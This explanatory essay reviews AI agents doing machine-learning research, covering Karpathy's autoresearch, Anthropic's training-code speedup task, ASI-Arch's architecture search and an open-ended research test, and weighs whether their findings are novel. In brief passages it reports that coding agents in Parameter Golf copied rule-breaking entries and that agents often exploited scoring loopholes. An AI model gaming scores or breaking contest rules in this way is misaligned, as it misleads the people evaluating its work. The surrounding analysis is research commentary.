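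In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines that lets an agent experiment on a small language model. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, the agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

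These changes were refinements, and some were closer to repairs. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and parameters that lacked a penalty on large values. Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Testing many changes on the same data produces false successes. If 700 useless changes each had a 2% chance of looking helpful, about 14 would pass. Karpathy said that some gains from one session did not appear in the next. But the changes he kept also sped up training of a larger model, so the gains were probably not all luck.

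Anthropic reports a much larger gain on a different task. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. By the company's own measurements, published in *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. If the faster program does the same calculations at the same precision, a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. The result is therefore good evidence that agents have become better at engineering, but a poor guide to how much they could speed up code that experts have already optimized.

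### A search for new architectures

Other agents could change the model itself. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new kinds of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the computation only doubles.

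ASI-Arch proposed designs, wrote the code and trained 1,773 models of about 20 million parameters each. It compared them with DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. About 150 of the promising designs were then tested at 340 million parameters, where 105 achieved what Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art results. The researchers then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. Averaged over 14 tests, the best scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, while Mamba-2 scored 0.34 points above it.

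The first version of the paper presented ASI-Arch as a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery. Critics thought the winning designs might have scored well by chance, and objected that a third of the score guiding the search came from a language model's opinion. They also pointed out that the scaling law was a straight line on one graph. The number of successes would grow linearly even if the system learned nothing, as long as each attempt had the same 6% chance of success.

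The published scores support the worry about chance. Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. One of the 14 tests appears to have only 120 questions. The two models differed by six answers on that test, which is enough to move the overall average by 0.36 points, about as much as Mamba-2's whole advantage. The best ASI-Arch design may well be better than DeltaNet, but a single training run of each is weak evidence.

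The comparison also gave each model the same amount of text, although DeltaNet trained faster and could have processed 21% to 48% more text than the five new designs in the same time. Better kernels might narrow this gap, but *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a later paper on the same search, acknowledges that the system could not write them.

The new designs make small changes to the architecture. Most add paths for information and gates that control how much each path contributes. A language model judged that 51.7% of the design ideas came from human papers, 38.2% from the system's earlier experiments, and 10.1% from neither. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original, so originality seems to have made a design less likely to be among the best.

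*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a newer search that got further with fewer attempts, in which a team of agents tested 63 candidates. The chosen design scored 50.00% on finding information in a passage, compared with 28.91% for GDN2, a strong recent design. Its average on common-sense questions was almost the same as GDN2's, at 44.63% compared with 44.48%. It also did best in every category among four designs trained at 1.3 billion parameters. Linear attention often loses details because it keeps only a limited-size summary of the text, so an improvement in retrieval this large would be useful. The design is still a variant of linear attention, which makes it a smaller step than the move from recurrent networks to transformers.

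### Open-ended questions

All these agents had a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analyzing tables no longer resemble earlier data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate GPU credits. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

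The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early approaches. But the agents rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and did not return to them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and weakened their claims.

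Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues therefore doubt that more compute would have changed the result, especially since the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the evaluators are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The evaluators have published the reviews and many of the records, so others can check their judgment.

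### What the rules allow

| Study | What agents could change | Result | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Optimizer and related settings | 2% fewer steps than the human record | Refinement |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training program | Up to 46% of known speedups, with hints | Known refinements |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Training program | 11% less training time | Refinement |
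| Anthropic | Training code | About 52-fold speedup | Refinement |
| Xu and colleagues | Attention layer | 0.97 points above DeltaNet | Small change of architecture |
| *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* | Attention layer | Much better retrieval | Small change of architecture |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Almost anything relevant to the question | Two rejected papers | None |

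None of these agents found a new approach for the whole field, and most could not have, because their tasks fixed the model, dataset and score. A vision researcher in 2011 who could adjust only the settings of an existing classifier could not have produced AlexNet. Such tasks measure how well agents do what Kuhn called normal science, which is work within an accepted paradigm.

The studies also used little compute. Prime Intellect's whole study used about 1/25,000 of the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. The 10²⁷ FLOP a year available to the company in the previous section's example would be enough for 50,000 such studies.

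When people compete under similar limits, they also produce mostly refinements. In the contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s, or 1.3 GPU-hours, about the same as one of Prime Intellect's runs. The finished model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Runpod, which provided the computers, says that OpenAI's starting program scored 1.2244 and that entrants reached 1.1228 within five days.

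More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and many were small changes to the leading entries at the time. Several of the strongest used better ways to store parameters in fewer bits. This helped because the rules set a limit of 16 megabytes, which holds 8 million parameters at 16 bits each but 16 million at 8 bits. A few entrants added mechanisms they had invented.

OpenAI also ran a track that valued technical interest more than the score. It drew much stranger models, including some that did not generate text one piece at a time. Half of the ranked entries on this track beat the starting program, and the best scored 1.12. So the novelty in the agent studies was probably modest partly because of what their rules rewarded. Parameter Golf is a poor control group, though, because the vast majority of entrants used coding agents. OpenAI thinks the agents made speculative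 ideas much easier to try, but the agents also copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules.

Agents seem to have the same difficulty with novelty across many tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 agent solutions to AI research problems and finds that most combine established techniques. When agents departed from those techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a new method that worked. In chip design, *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) counts one new mechanism in 72 submissions, and that mechanism made performance worse.

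These results will quickly become outdated. In 2025, agents that were given ideas as hints recovered less than half of the speedup from those ideas. A year later, newer agents beat the human record in a related contest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models.

### Weak ideas or weak tests

Agents might find little that is new because they rarely think of good ideas, or because their experiments are too small to show which ideas are good. The chance that a proposed idea becomes a discovery is

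share of ideas that are good × chance that a test reveals a good one

If 0.5% of ideas become discoveries, it could be because 1% are good and tests reveal half of the good ones, or because half are good and tests reveal 1% of them.

The optimizer contest provides some evidence that the ideas of Prime Intellect's agents were weak. While the agents were working, people submitted new methods that succeeded on the same small model, so the test was large enough to show that at least some new ideas work. But the agents found no such ideas during the session that required novelty.

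Too little compute is a more plausible explanation in architecture search. ASI-Arch's screening runs each used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a quarter of AlexNet's training compute. A design had to beat DeltaNet at that size to advance, so an idea that helps only in larger models would have failed the screening.

Agents can also test a good idea badly. Prime Intellect's agents often tried a new optimizer without readjusting the step size, and Codex ended some runs too early. In the first session, the agents gave up on an optimizer called SOAP, but both final recipes used a version of it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that rediscovered several well-known results but missed others that its instructions had named, so better ideas alone would not have helped it much.

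An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect ideas that agents had proposed and discarded, along with ideas from people working on the same problem. Engineers who did not know where each idea came from would test all of them carefully on small models, then on much larger ones.

| Result for the agents' discarded ideas | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many succeed in the careful small tests | The agents tested them badly |
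| They succeed only in large tests, about as often as people's ideas | The agents had too little compute |
| They fail at both sizes, while some of the people's ideas succeed | The agents had weak ideas |
| Both groups' ideas fail at both sizes | Few good ideas of this kind are left |

Each idea should get the same number of tuning runs, because extra tuning can make an idea look better than it is. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns of the same problem in comparisons of research systems. The people's ideas should also be newer than the agents' training data, or the agents may have read about them. The agents should explore widely before the experiment begins. *AIM* (2026) argues that covering more ideas helps most when good ones are rare among many that look plausible.

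If 5% of people's ideas and 1% of agents' ideas were good, the experiment would need about 280 ideas from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each idea once with 10²¹ FLOP would take roughly 700 H100-hours. All 560 tests would take about 390,000 H100-hours and cost $1.2 million at $3 an hour. Prime Intellect has published the ideas from its failed novelty session, so another group could start with those.
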